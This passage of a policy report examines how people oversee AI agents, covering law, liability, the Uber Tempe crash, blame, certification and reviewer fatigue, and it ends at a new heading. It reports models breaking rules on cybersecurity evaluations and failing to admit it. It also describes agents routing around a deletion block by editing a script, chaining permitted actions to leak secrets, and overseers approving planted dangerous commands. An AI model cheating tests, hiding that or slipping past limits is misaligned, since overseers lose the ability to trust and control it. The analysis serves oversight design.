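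The United States has no general federal law on overseeing AI agents. A White House memo of April 2025 required federal agencies to introduce training and suitable human oversight for "high-impact" AI within a year, with a fail-safe where practicable. It does not apply to private companies. NIST, the federal standards agency, began work on voluntary standards for AI agents in February 2026.

California has a more exact test of whether a human is involved. From 1 January 2027, its privacy rules cover businesses that use automated technology in place of human judgment for important decisions, such as hiring and lending. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A manager with 14 seconds per application would probably fail this test. A business without such a person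 must tell people about the technology and usually let them opt out or appeal.

### Does anyone need a licence to run an agent?

None of these laws and frameworks would require people to be licensed or registered to run AI agents. The AI Act requires developers to register most high-risk systems in an EU database and public authorities to register their use of them, but neither duty applies to the individual overseer. Tracing an agent's identity, as Bengio and colleagues recommend, could reveal which company runs it but not whether anyone there is competent to oversee it.

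American proposals for AI licences have focused on developers. In 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies to get a licence to develop sophisticated general-purpose models. The closest existing rule for individuals is probably FINRA's requirement that people responsible for trading algorithms pass an exam. It could cover someone responsible for an agent that trades shares, but not someone whose agent does unrelated work, such as ordering office furniture.

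### When an agent makes a contract

If a company's AI purchasing agent orders 5,000 lamps instead of 50, the company may have to pay for them. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted, two computer programs can form a contract even if no person knew about it or reviewed the terms. The act dates from 1999, but its definition of an "electronic agent" is broad enough to include an AI agent. The act lets a person who mistypes an order to a seller's computer cancel it under certain conditions. It has no similar rule for when a company's own agent makes the mistake, so the company has to rely on ordinary contract law.

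In 2017 a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, cut off market prices to a trading program owned by the company B2C2. The program used a built-in price instead and sold B2C2's currency for about 250 times the going rate. Quoine reversed the trades, but in 2020 Singapore's highest court ruled that it had no right to do so. To decide whether B2C2 had taken advantage of a known mistake, the judges looked at what its programmer had known and intended, since the program couldn't know anything. If an AI agent worked out its own price, a court might find much less evidence of what anyone intended.

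A 2024 model law from the UN's trade law commission, which countries can choose to adopt, attributes an AI agent's action to whoever uses the agent. But the other party can't rely on the action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that. For example, a supplier might not be able to rely on an agent's order for 5,000 lamps from a corner shop, but probably could if the order came from a hotel chain.

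### When an agent causes a loss

In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after his flight. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and it refused to pay. It argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot said, which the British Columbia tribunal hearing the case took as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. In 2024 the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees, because it hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information, but it would be strange if companies weren't also responsible for what their AI agents do.

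California has since removed a similar defence. Under a statute that took effect in January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The injured person must still prove the rest of the case, including that the defendant's conduct caused the harm.

The EU's revised product liability directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so a developer can be liable for a defect even if it wasn't careless. The developer can't reduce its liability by arguing that someone else, such as an overseer, should have caught the defect. This removes one reason for a developer to appoint a powerless overseer.

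But the directive covers only death, injury, damage to property and loss of data suffered by individuals, and it excludes property and data used only for work. A family may have a claim if an agent deletes their photographs, but the online shop that loses its orders doesn't, and neither does an applicant who loses the chance of a job. The European Commission proposed another directive to make it easier to sue over harm from AI, but withdrew it in 2025. People with purely financial losses therefore mostly depend on contracts and national law, and will often have to prove that the operating organisation was careless. Records showing that one manager had 14 seconds for each application would help them do so.

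## When is it fair to hold the overseer responsible?

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was at the wheel to watch the car and take over in an emergency. She was the only person prosecutors charged over the death. Both she and her employer made serious mistakes, so the case is a good test of theories about when an overseer deserves blame.

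### The crash in Tempe

The car was a modified Volvo travelling at about 44 mph. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the six seconds before impact in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | The car's software | The driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down |
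| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision, but holds off braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts to slow the car gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

Each time the software changed its classification, it discarded the record of where Herzberg had been, so it couldn't work out that she was walking across the road. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. They had added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The car travelled nearly 19 metres in that second without alerting Vasquez. Even after the delay, it would brake hard only if that could prevent a crash, not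 to make one less severe.

Vasquez spent about a third of the time the car was moving looking down towards where the NTSB said she had put her phone. The phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, although Uber banned phone use. Her lawyers said the show was only playing in the background and she was looking at work messages on a second phone. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

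Uber had also removed several protections. The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic brakes, but Uber switched them off whenever its software was driving, partly because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. The car's automatic brakes prevented the collision in 17 and cut the speed at impact to below 10 mph in the other three.

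About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars. Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. Their checks between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had looked at Vasquez's recordings.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (Billeaud and Snow, 2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023 and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with Herzberg's family. In 2019 a county prosecutor had found no basis for criminal charges against the company.

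### Nobody, or the nearest person?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". People normally hold someone responsible for a machine's behaviour only if that person could foresee and control it. If a machine learns from experience, its makers can't fully predict its behaviour and its users can't fully control it. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of the harm they cause.

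In Tempe this gap was small. Perhaps nobody could have predicted that the software would mistake Herzberg for a vehicle and then for a bicycle. But Uber trained its drivers to look out for people crossing away from crosswalks, so it knew that this happened. People at Uber also decided to delay the braking and to switch off Volvo's system. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote that the sequence of events was "predictable except for the exact time and place".

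The same is true of many accidents with AI agents. An online shop can foresee that an agent with permission to delete orders will sometimes delete the wrong ones, even if it can't foresee which. Matthias's argument works better for a kind of harm that nobody had reason to expect.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish worries that people will blame somebody too readily when an automated system fails. She compares the human in the system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

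The outcome of the Tempe case fits Elish's description, since the only person convicted was Vasquez, who was in the driver's seat. But she had more control than the description suggests, because she had a brake pedal, a steering wheel and a clear view of the road.

Small changes to the case would make Vasquez much less blameworthy. Uber also required its drivers to record unusual events on a tablet, which meant looking away from the road. If Vasquez had been doing that when Herzberg stepped into the lane, the car would still have hit Herzberg, but the fault would have been mainly Uber's for giving one person both jobs. If Vasquez's mind had simply wandered after 19 uneventful minutes, she would have failed as most people would, which is less blameworthy than choosing to start a television show. Her lawyers' account, in which she was reading work messages, falls somewhere in between.

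An overseer can deserve some of the blame and still be made to take blame that belongs to others. The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and failure to deal with complacency as contributing factors. The criminal case dealt only with her conduct.

### Control by people who aren't there

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed in 2018 that people can have "meaningful human control" over a machine without operating it. They set two conditions. Under the tracking condition, the machine's behaviour must respond to the relevant human reasons, including moral ones. Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the machine must understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

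Uber's car failed the tracking condition. A person in the road is a very good reason to brake, but the car responded properly only if the person was using a crosswalk or the software had correctly identified them.

The tracing condition is harder to assess. Vasquez knew it was her job to prevent a crash, and her training had covered the system's limitations. Uber's engineers understood the one-second delay far better than a driver would, but they may have considered road safety the driver's job. If so, the people who best understood the danger did not accept responsibility for it, and the condition failed.

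This account suits AI agents that act too fast for anyone to interrupt. If a manager knows what an agent can do with its permissions, sets a limit of 20 deletions and accepts responsibility for that limit, the agent can be under meaningful human control even while the manager is asleep. But the theory is vague about whose reasons should count when people disagree. It is also more useful for detecting a lack of control than for dividing blame among Vasquez, the engineers and the managers who removed the second driver.

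### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) offer a more practical test in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. It includes self-control as well as the three conditions that Langer and Sterz presented at the 2025 seminar, and an overseer is effective only if all four hold:

- **Causal power:** the overseer can change what the system does or what results from it. A stop button that doesn't work gives no such power.
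- **Epistemic access:** the overseer knows enough about the situation to recognise the risk and choose an action that reduces it.
- **Self-control:** the overseer can decide what to do and carry it out, which requires being awake and able to pay attention.
- **Fitting intentions:** the overseer wants to reduce the risk.

Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible, and that adding the fourth makes them effective. An overseer who doesn't care can therefore be ineffective and still fully to blame. A conscientious overseer who lacks the power or knowledge to prevent harm is not to blame for it.

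Vasquez had causal power, and she would have had enough knowledge if she had looked up. It is doubtful whether she had self-control. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who watches a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person can't help losing focus and so lacks self-control in the relevant sense. Such dullness would partly excuse a driver who drifted off, but it is a weak excuse for Vasquez, who had started a show on her phone before the car reached the public road.

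Uber's managers met the first three conditions too. They could have kept the second driver, they knew from their own checks that drivers used phones, and nobody forced them to put more cars on the road. Sterz and colleagues allow several people to be responsible for the same harm, so blaming the managers doesn't require excusing Vasquez.

### One agent or fifty

A programmer who oversees one coding agent can easily meet all four conditions if the agent asks before it deletes anything. The programmer knows which orders are duplicates, can take a minute to read the command, and can refuse it. If they approve the command without reading it and it deletes the wrong orders, it is fair to blame them. If the agent doesn't ask and the deletion takes 0.3 seconds, the programmer has no power to stop it, even with only one agent to watch. Any blame then belongs to whoever let the agent delete orders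 without approval, who may be the same programmer.

An overseer of 50 busy agents who reviewed only their irreversible actions would get about 62 approval requests an hour, which is manageable at half a minute each. In theory, the overseer would have the power and the time to refuse any of them.

The other conditions are much weaker. The overseer has to remember what 50 agents are doing, and half a minute may not be enough time to check. They would also reach their fiftieth request within the first hour. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, testers who had already seen 50 or more requests refused only about 5% of the dangerous ones. If nearly everyone in that position would have approved a command, it is hard to justify blaming one person for approving it, unless they could have done better with reasonable effort.

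That still leaves about 7,700 actions an hour that the overseer never approves and mostly never sees. The overseer can't be responsible for each of those, but could be responsible for ignoring an alert or for failing to tell a manager that they had stopped keeping up.

Responsibility also depends on who chose to run 50 agents. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but is still to blame for deciding to drive. Similarly, a programmer who starts 50 agents and turns off the permission requests can't use the resulting overload as an excuse. If a manager assigned the 50 agents and the programmer would have risked their job by refusing, the manager bears most of the blame.

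Employers also influence the other conditions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the four conditions to the design of oversight jobs and suggests that a stimulating task and some autonomy help people stay attentive. An employer who creates a job that nobody could do attentively for eight hours is partly responsible for the inattention.

### When an overseer makes a bad system look safe

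In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) reviewed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. He found that these rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, although most research suggests that people can't do so reliably. He concluded that the rules give a false sense of security, which lets governments adopt faulty systems. When something goes wrong, agencies and their suppliers can then blame the employee who used the system.

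In Green's main example, Detroit police arrested an innocent man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The police chief and representatives of the three companies behind the system blamed the officers, whose investigative work the chief called "sloppy". The department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. But the chief himself had said the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but they had no say in whether the department used the system.

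Arizona's rules at the time of the Tempe crash support Green's argument. Under an order the governor had signed 17 days earlier, a company testing cars with nobody inside had to state in writing that the cars could fall back to a safe state on their own. A company with a person in the car didn't have to, so Uber submitted no such statement. Vasquez's presence therefore reduced what Uber had to tell the state about the car. The state didn't check these statements, though, so one from Uber might have changed nothing.

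*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), which discusses British and EU law, sorts the ways human oversight can fail. It finds that many of these failures are outside the overseer's control and warns lawmakers against "scapegoating".

Green would replace the general requirement for human oversight with a burden of proof on agencies. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and have the public review and approve the plan. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB similarly recommended that Arizona require companies to submit a plan for dealing with inattentive drivers, which experts would evaluate before the companies could test their cars.

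Most of Green's evidence comes from officials who use risk scores or face matches, and it may not apply equally to programmers who know their own code. Even among officials the results are mixed, and Green acknowledges that staff at a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania overrode many of their algorithm's errors. Sterz and colleagues warn against giving up on oversight before anyone has defined what would make it effective.

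### What is the person there to do?

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) think that lawmakers often add a person to an automated system without deciding what that person is for. They call one common mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists, dating back to 1951, of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers fall into it when they expect that combining flexible people with consistent machines will give them both qualities, and overlook the problems the combination creates, such as people trusting the machine too much.

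Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles for the human. Someone in a corrective role catches errors, someone in a resilience role takes over when the system fails, and someone in a friction role slows the process down. Other roles include an accountability role, in which the person is there to bear responsibility, and a "warm body" role, which mainly preserves a job.

These roles need different working conditions. To correct an agent's mistakes, an overseer needs time, information and the power to refuse. To slow an agent down, an overseer may only need to approve a batch of emails once a day. A person can be held accountable without any of these, so an employer can appear to have a safeguard when it really has a crumple zone. Uber needed Vasquez to take over in an emergency, but it also had her collect data for its engineers and gave her car no working backup.

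A clear role makes blame fairer because everyone knows in advance what the overseer must do. If a company's written instructions require the overseer to check the recipient and amount of each payment, it is reasonable to blame them for missing a wrong amount, but not for missing a flaw in the agent's code. The employer must also limit the role to something a person can do, so an instruction to catch all errors would be unfair even though it is clear.

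### The case for naming someone

Despite these arguments, companies have reason to name an individual who is responsible for each agent. If nobody in particular is responsible, everyone can assume that somebody else is watching the agent. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who expect to explain their decisions may pay more attention and try harder to understand the system.

If overseers have to write a report each time they override the system, but not when they accept its output, they may stop overriding it. Crootof and colleagues describe a similar concern about medicine. Once diagnostic software becomes good enough, courts might hold doctors liable for harm if they depart from its advice, so doctors would learn to defer to it. An employer who wants honest oversight should therefore ask overseers to explain some of their approvals as well as their overrides.

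The incentive also seems to depend on having a real choice. In the experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt they knew less and had less to do with the crash than those who had one. The experiment measured feelings rather than performance, but it suggests that giving someone the title of overseer without any real power won't make them feel responsible.

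Naming a contact person also helps people outside the company. A supplier that gets an order for 5,000 lamps at midnight, or a police force that receives a strange tip from an AI model, needs to know whom to call. The contact has to be reachable but doesn't have to be at fault for anything.

The strongest reason to name an overseer is that a person with clear authority can stop a system without waiting for permission, which nobody did at Knight Capital. The overseer also needs to know that their employer will support them if the stop proves unnecessary.

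The named person therefore needs power over the things that make the system dangerous. At Uber, the driver could stop one car, but only a manager could bring back the second driver or have supervisors watch the recordings. Uber had no dedicated safety manager, and its head of operations was meant to cover that job too. After the crash, the company created a separate safety department and let any employee ask for testing to stop over a safety concern. A company using AI agents could similarly name two people, one to stop a running agent and another to answer for how many agents each person oversees.

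### Blame, liability and the duty to answer

People often use "responsible" to mean three things. A person deserves blame if they did wrong and could have acted otherwise. They are legally liable if a court can punish them or make them pay. They have a duty to answer if others can require them to explain what happened and why. Sterz and colleagues warn that their account of moral responsibility is not a blueprint for legal responsibility, which varies between countries and areas of law.

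In Tempe, blame, liability and the duty to explain fell on different parties. Vasquez and some of Uber's managers deserved blame. Vasquez bore the criminal liability, while Uber paid the settlement. Uber had to answer the NTSB's questions and provided detailed data from the car. The NTSB doesn't assign fault, and US law bars its accident reports from use as evidence in lawsuits for damages. These limits make it easier for people to be frank about mistakes, and the NTSB's investigation explained far more about Uber's part in the death than the criminal case did.

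Separating the three also removes much of the worry about a responsibility gap. A law can require a company to compensate victims even if nobody did anything wrong, as some liability rules for self-driving cars and defective software already do. Victims can then get paid without anyone proving that an overseer was at fault, even where the law gives the overseer immunity, as Britain's does for the person in the seat of a self-driving car.

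Money may not be enough for a bereaved family, though. The philosopher John Danaher has described a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for a harm caused by a machine but nobody deserves punishment. He warns that they may pick a scapegoat. A full public explanation might reduce the pressure to punish someone, and a company can owe one even when no individual is to blame.

Suppose an agent deletes a shop's orders while one programmer is watching 50 agents because a manager told them to. The shop owes its customers refunds whoever is at fault. The manager deserves most of the blame, unless the programmer ignored a clear warning. The programmer may still have to explain what they saw and approved, because nobody else was there. But unless the shop recorded how many agents were running and who set that number, the programmer will have trouble proving that the manager was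 to blame.

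## Which parts of operator certification could apply to AI agents?

Certification works fairly well for drones and driverless cars because most of them meet six conditions. They belong to a stable type, engineers know how they usually fail, and they have operating limits they can't exceed. They can reach a safe fallback, they rarely need help, and an identifiable organisation runs them.

Some AI agents meet nearly all of these conditions and others almost none. The online shop might use both kinds. Its refund agent can only read customers' complaints and refund up to $50 per order and $2,000 a day. Its general agent can run commands on the shop's servers, change the database, send email and buy things with the company card.

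### Two agents and six conditions

Wing's waiver for 50 drones covers only the model of drone in its application. An agent is harder to specify. Reid and colleagues describe it as an AI model plus the software that turns the model's output into actions and gives the model tools. The developer can replace the model, the shop can add a tool, and even a small change in the instructions' wording can affect what the agent does. The shop can keep its refund agent fairly stable by holding the model, tools and instructions constant, and rerunning a few hundred old complaints whenever it does change one of them. This helps much less with the general agent, which gets a different job every day.

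Drone engineers can list the failures that matter most, such as a lost radio link or a flat battery, and test how the drone responds to each. The shop can write a similar list for refunds: the wrong customer, the wrong amount, the same refund twice, or a customer who talks the agent into paying. A list for the general agent has no obvious end. Few people, for example, would have thought to test whether an agent might send the police a false murder tip. Reid and colleagues note that AI models make things up, lose track of long tasks and misstate their confidence, and that researchers still find these faults hard to characterise. Agents do best in software work, where errors show up quickly, so a good record there is weak evidence about legal work.

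A written instruction to an agent is a much weaker limit than a drone's geofence, which is built into software. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and found that all five sometimes broke the rules, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). The refund cap is a real limit because the payment system rejects a refund of $51 whatever the agent has written. The general agent is harder to contain because a program that can run any command can usually reach the same result another way. If the shop stops it from deleting orders, the agent can still edit the script that clears out old orders every night.

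When the refund agent is unsure, it can leave the complaint for a person, and the customer only waits a day. The general agent has no single fallback like this. If it is moving the shop to a new server and halts after switching off the old one, the shop goes offline. Someone would have to work out safe stopping points for each task before it starts.

If the refund agent handles 400 complaints a day and passes on 5% of them, one person can easily answer the 20 requests. With a general agent, a low number of requests can be misleading. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a post on Anthropic's product site, reports that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than under its previous default. The interval grew because an automated checker replaced step-by-step approval, so it doesn't show that the agent needs less checking.

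The shop runs and pays for both agents, so both have an identifiable operating organisation. But once the general agent places orders or sends messages on the open internet, the people and agents it deals with may not know who runs it. Reid and colleagues warn that the available safeguards then depend increasingly on shared rules and public infrastructure that no single company controls.

The refund agent meets the six conditions about as well as a drone does, while the general agent reliably meets only the last one, and only inside the shop's own systems. A regulator could certify one agent for one job, with a fixed version and fixed permissions, but a certificate for a general agent would be little help in predicting what it might do next.

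### Utah's AI prescriptions

Utah has approved a company called Nolla Health to use an AI agent for one narrow medical job, writing first prescriptions for acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), patients scan their faces with an app and enter their medical history. The software then scores the acne, picks one of eight creams and gels, and sends the prescription to a pharmacy.

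Utah's agreement with Nolla resembles a certificate for one deployment. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each agreement covers one company, one product and one set of tasks, initially for up to a year. Under what the state calls "hard stops", Nolla's software must block or refer to a doctor anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne.

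Doctors check less of the software's work as its record grows:

| Patients | Review |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Physicians approve every prescription before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Next 400 | The software sends prescriptions itself, and a physician reviews them each week |
| After 500 | A physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month |

In Nolla's first stage, two physicians must approve each prescription independently. The company can apply to move to lighter review only if the physicians have agreed with the software in at least 95% of cases and it has missed no hard stops. The company must also report any critical failure or severe side effect within 24 hours, and every prescription then goes back to a physician for approval.

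This schedule is good at finding common errors but would often miss rare ones. If the software chose a harmful treatment for one patient in 100, the chance of no one being affected would be 37% among the first 100 patients and less than 1% among the first 500. If it did so for one patient in 1,000, probably none of the first 500 would be affected. That may be acceptable for acne creams, since Nolla's chief executive says their most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. It would be a poor way to approve software that prescribes blood thinners. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, objects even to using the software for acne creams. He told the Los Angeles Times that AI which practises medicine on its own should meet the same high standards as people, and that he doesn't think it can.

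The 95% figure is also limited because it measures how often doctors agree with the software, not whether patients get better. Doctors often disagree with each other. If two doctors agreed in only 80% of cases, no software could agree with each of them in 95%. A company called Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions in a pilot that began earlier. According to early data from the State of Utah, reviewers in that pilot agreed with the software about as often as with one another. Agreement is better evidence if the doctor chooses a treatment before seeing the software's choice, because automation bias could otherwise raise the figure.

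Doctronic's agreement originally allowed lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total. The state changed this to 250 for each group of medicines, presumably because a good record with one group is weak evidence of how the system will do with another. The shop should likewise judge its agents separately on each task. If an agent has issued a thousand correct refunds, the shop has reason to check its refunds less often, but not to let it start ordering stock.

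After the 500th patient, up to 90% of Nolla's prescriptions could go out under the name of a doctor who never saw them. That could make the doctor a moral crumple zone. Utah has partly guarded against this by requiring the companies to carry insurance or set aside money for claims, and forbidding them from broadly disclaiming liability to patients. The Medical Licensing Board, which had protested that the state didn't consult it about Doctronic, also chose a physician to oversee Nolla's reviews. The doctor named on the prescriptions would still need a way to stop the software if the monthly sample showed a worrying pattern.

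### A licence for the overseer

The physicians who check Nolla's work have medical licences but don't need a separate licence to oversee AI. This is probably the right approach in other fields too, because judging an agent's work mostly takes knowledge of the field. For example, an accountant can see that a payment was recorded in the wrong year, which an expert in AI models may miss.

A general licence for overseers could still test useful skills, such as setting an agent's permissions, reading its log and stopping it safely. Candidates could practise on a simulated agent that makes planted mistakes, much as nuclear operators practise for accidents. But the job changes faster than most exams. An exam written for Claude Code in July 2026 would have tested how well people approve commands one at a time. In August the default changed, and an automated checker took over most of that job.

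An exam also measures people when they are alert, so it can't show whether they still read the fiftieth request of an ordinary afternoon.

The best argument for a licence is that it gives the overseer some independence. A person who could lose their licence for overseeing 50 agents badly has a strong reason to refuse to take on that many, and an employer would find it harder to replace them with someone who won't object. That benefit justifies requiring a licence where mistakes can injure people or move large sums of money, but not where an agent only answers questions about a bakery's opening hours.

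### A certificate for the organisation

Vorwerck reports that Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, gave Claude Code to all 550 of its employees and connected it to its main customer and data systems. Licensing them all would be slow, and many would have moved on to other tools by the time they passed. An auditor could instead check the company once a year. Similarly, the proposed Part 108 would have the FAA check drone companies more than individuals.

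The auditor could ask for a list of the company's agents, what each may do, which person can stop it and who decides how many each person oversees. Records of what the agents did also matter. Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at Garner, said it would be "very dangerous" to let everyone build their own workflows without them.

The main weakness is that a company can pass a review of its documents even if its controls don't work in practice. Knight Capital's chief executive certified its trading controls five months before they failed. An auditor of AI agents should therefore test some controls directly, for example by timing how long a night-shift worker takes to stop an agent, trying a payment just above the limit, or planting a harmful request in the queue to see who approves it. Utah has independent firms examine the software's decisions and stress-test its safeguards, so it doesn't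 have to rely only on the companies' reports.

Certification also costs a small company more in proportion to its size. A freelance programmer with one coding agent can hardly pay for an annual audit. A regulator could exempt agents that can't spend more than a small sum, contact strangers or delete anything without a backup. The exemption would also give small companies a reason to limit their agents' permissions.

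### A daily budget for review

An auditor would also want to know whether the company has enough people to do the checking it promises. Suppose the shop has grown and its agents now take 20,000 actions a day. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of actions by its customers' agents were irreversible. At that rate, the shop's agents would take 160 irreversible actions a day, though the true share for a shop could be quite different.

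Each review takes three minutes, which is enough time to read the request, open the customer's record and check the amount. Each person does at most four hours of careful review a day and spends the rest of the shift on other work. The four-hour limit is a cautious guess and isn't based on measurement.

| What people review | Reviews a day | Hours | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 20,000 | 1,000 | 250 |
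| Only irreversible actions | 160 | 8 | 2 |
| Irreversible actions, plus 1% of the others flagged by mistake | 358 | 18 | 5 |

Reviewing everything would probably cost more than doing the work without agents. Two people can review the irreversible actions, but only if the software that identifies those actions is very accurate. The shop's agents take 19,840 reversible actions a day, so if the software wrongly flags one in 100 of them, the reviewers get another 198 requests a day and the shop needs five people. Most requests will then be false alarms, which encourages reviewers to stop reading them.

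A cap on reviews per person would make this shortage visible. With two reviewers limited to 80 reviews a day each, the 161st irreversible action has to wait until tomorrow or until the shop finds a third reviewer. A manager under pressure might relabel some actions as reversible to clear the queue. The company should therefore write down in advance which actions count as irreversible, and someone other than that manager should approve changes to the list.

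### Turan's model of a tired reviewer

Reviewing more actions can make a system less safe, if each review leaves the person less able to do the next one. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this with a simulated reviewer who is perfect at first and then tires. The reviewer's reliability r is the chance of catching a dangerous action after ℓ reviews:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

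C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews they can do before they start to tire. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each review, reaching 60% at the 45th and 20% at the 65th, and then stays at 20%.

Turan collected 125 actions that a coding agent might take and labelled 83 of them as dangerous enough to need a person's approval or a complete block. Simple rules and an AI model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that scored below a chosen threshold ran automatically, and the rest went to the simulated reviewer. A dangerous action could get through either because it scored too low to reach the reviewer or because the reviewer was too tired to catch it.

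Lowering the threshold reduces the first kind of miss but increases the second. Turan tried different thresholds to find the share of actions that should go to the reviewer:

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
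| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, more of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw every action, because reviewing the safe ones used up attention before some of the dangerous ones arrived.

Turan's result comes from a simulation with no human reviewers, and Turan chose the rate at which the simulated reviewer tires without fitting it to data. As Turan acknowledges, the result follows largely from that choice, so it shows what could happen if people tire in roughly this way, but isn't evidence that they do. The 64% figure also isn't a sensible target for a company, because two-thirds of the actions in Turan's deliberately hard set were dangerous, whereas nearly all of an ordinary agent's actions are harmless.

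Real reviewers could do better than Turan's simulated one because they can take breaks, which it never does. But they could also do worse, because they make mistakes when fresh. The testers in Anthropic's experiment missed most of the planted commands even near the start.

The result also depends on the order of review. If the reviewer sees the highest-scoring actions first, adding the low-scoring ones at the end can't make the earlier reviews worse, and the reviewer still catches at least 20% of the dangerous actions among those added. Reviewing everything would then be the safest choice in Turan's model, though still an expensive one. A company can put the riskiest requests first only when they can wait for an answer, as when it holds a day's outgoing emails until evening.

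Turan's formula also suggests that the shop should divide its 160 reviews between two people, even if one person is willing to do them all. If each person has a capacity of 50 and dangerous actions are spread evenly through the day, one person would catch about 55% of them, and two people doing 80 reviews each would catch about 88%. These percentages are only as reliable as the curve behind them, but two people would catch more than one in any model in which people tire.

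Turan also had an AI model label the 125 actions while playing three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The cautious one called 45 actions safe, and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. People may disagree less or more, but if a company tells its overseers to "check anything risky", each will probably check different things. A specific instruction, such as "check any payment to a new supplier", is easier to follow.

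### Limits on permissions and spending

Tight limits reduce the number of actions people have to review, and they keep working when the overseer is tired. Their main advantage is that the shop can work out the largest possible loss without knowing how the agent will fail. If the refund agent goes wrong on Friday morning and nobody looks until Monday, it can waste $6,000, because the payment system stops it at $2,000 a day. Without the daily limit, it could refund $50 on every order the shop had ever taken. Trading firms limit an algorithm's total position as well as the size of each order for the same reason.

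The companies that Vorwerck interviewed set limits by type of action. Engineers at Nuro, one of the driverless car companies that answered Senator Markey, block the most dangerous commands, including those that delete a folder and its contents. At Garner, Magnussen set up the automated checker so that it can't approve messages to other people, such as emails. That restriction would have stopped an agent from contacting a stranger without a person's approval.

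A limit can stop only the actions that pass through it. Turan acknowledges that the approval system built for the study relies on the agent to ask for permission, so it can't stop an action the agent takes without asking. A stronger design gives the agent no direct access to files, networks or money, and makes it send every request through a separate program that can refuse.

Even then, a series of permitted actions can add up to a forbidden one. Turan gives the example of an agent that reads a secret, writes it into a public file and uploads the file. A rule applied to one action at a time might allow all three. The shop could prevent this by separating the permissions, so that an agent with access to customers' passwords can't publish anything.

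Limits that are too tight fail because people remove them. If the general agent has to ask for a new permission every few minutes, the programmer will soon give it all of them. Temporary permissions help. For example, the shop could let the agent change the order database for one hour while it repairs a bug. The permission would then expire even if nobody remembered to remove it.

### Approving plans

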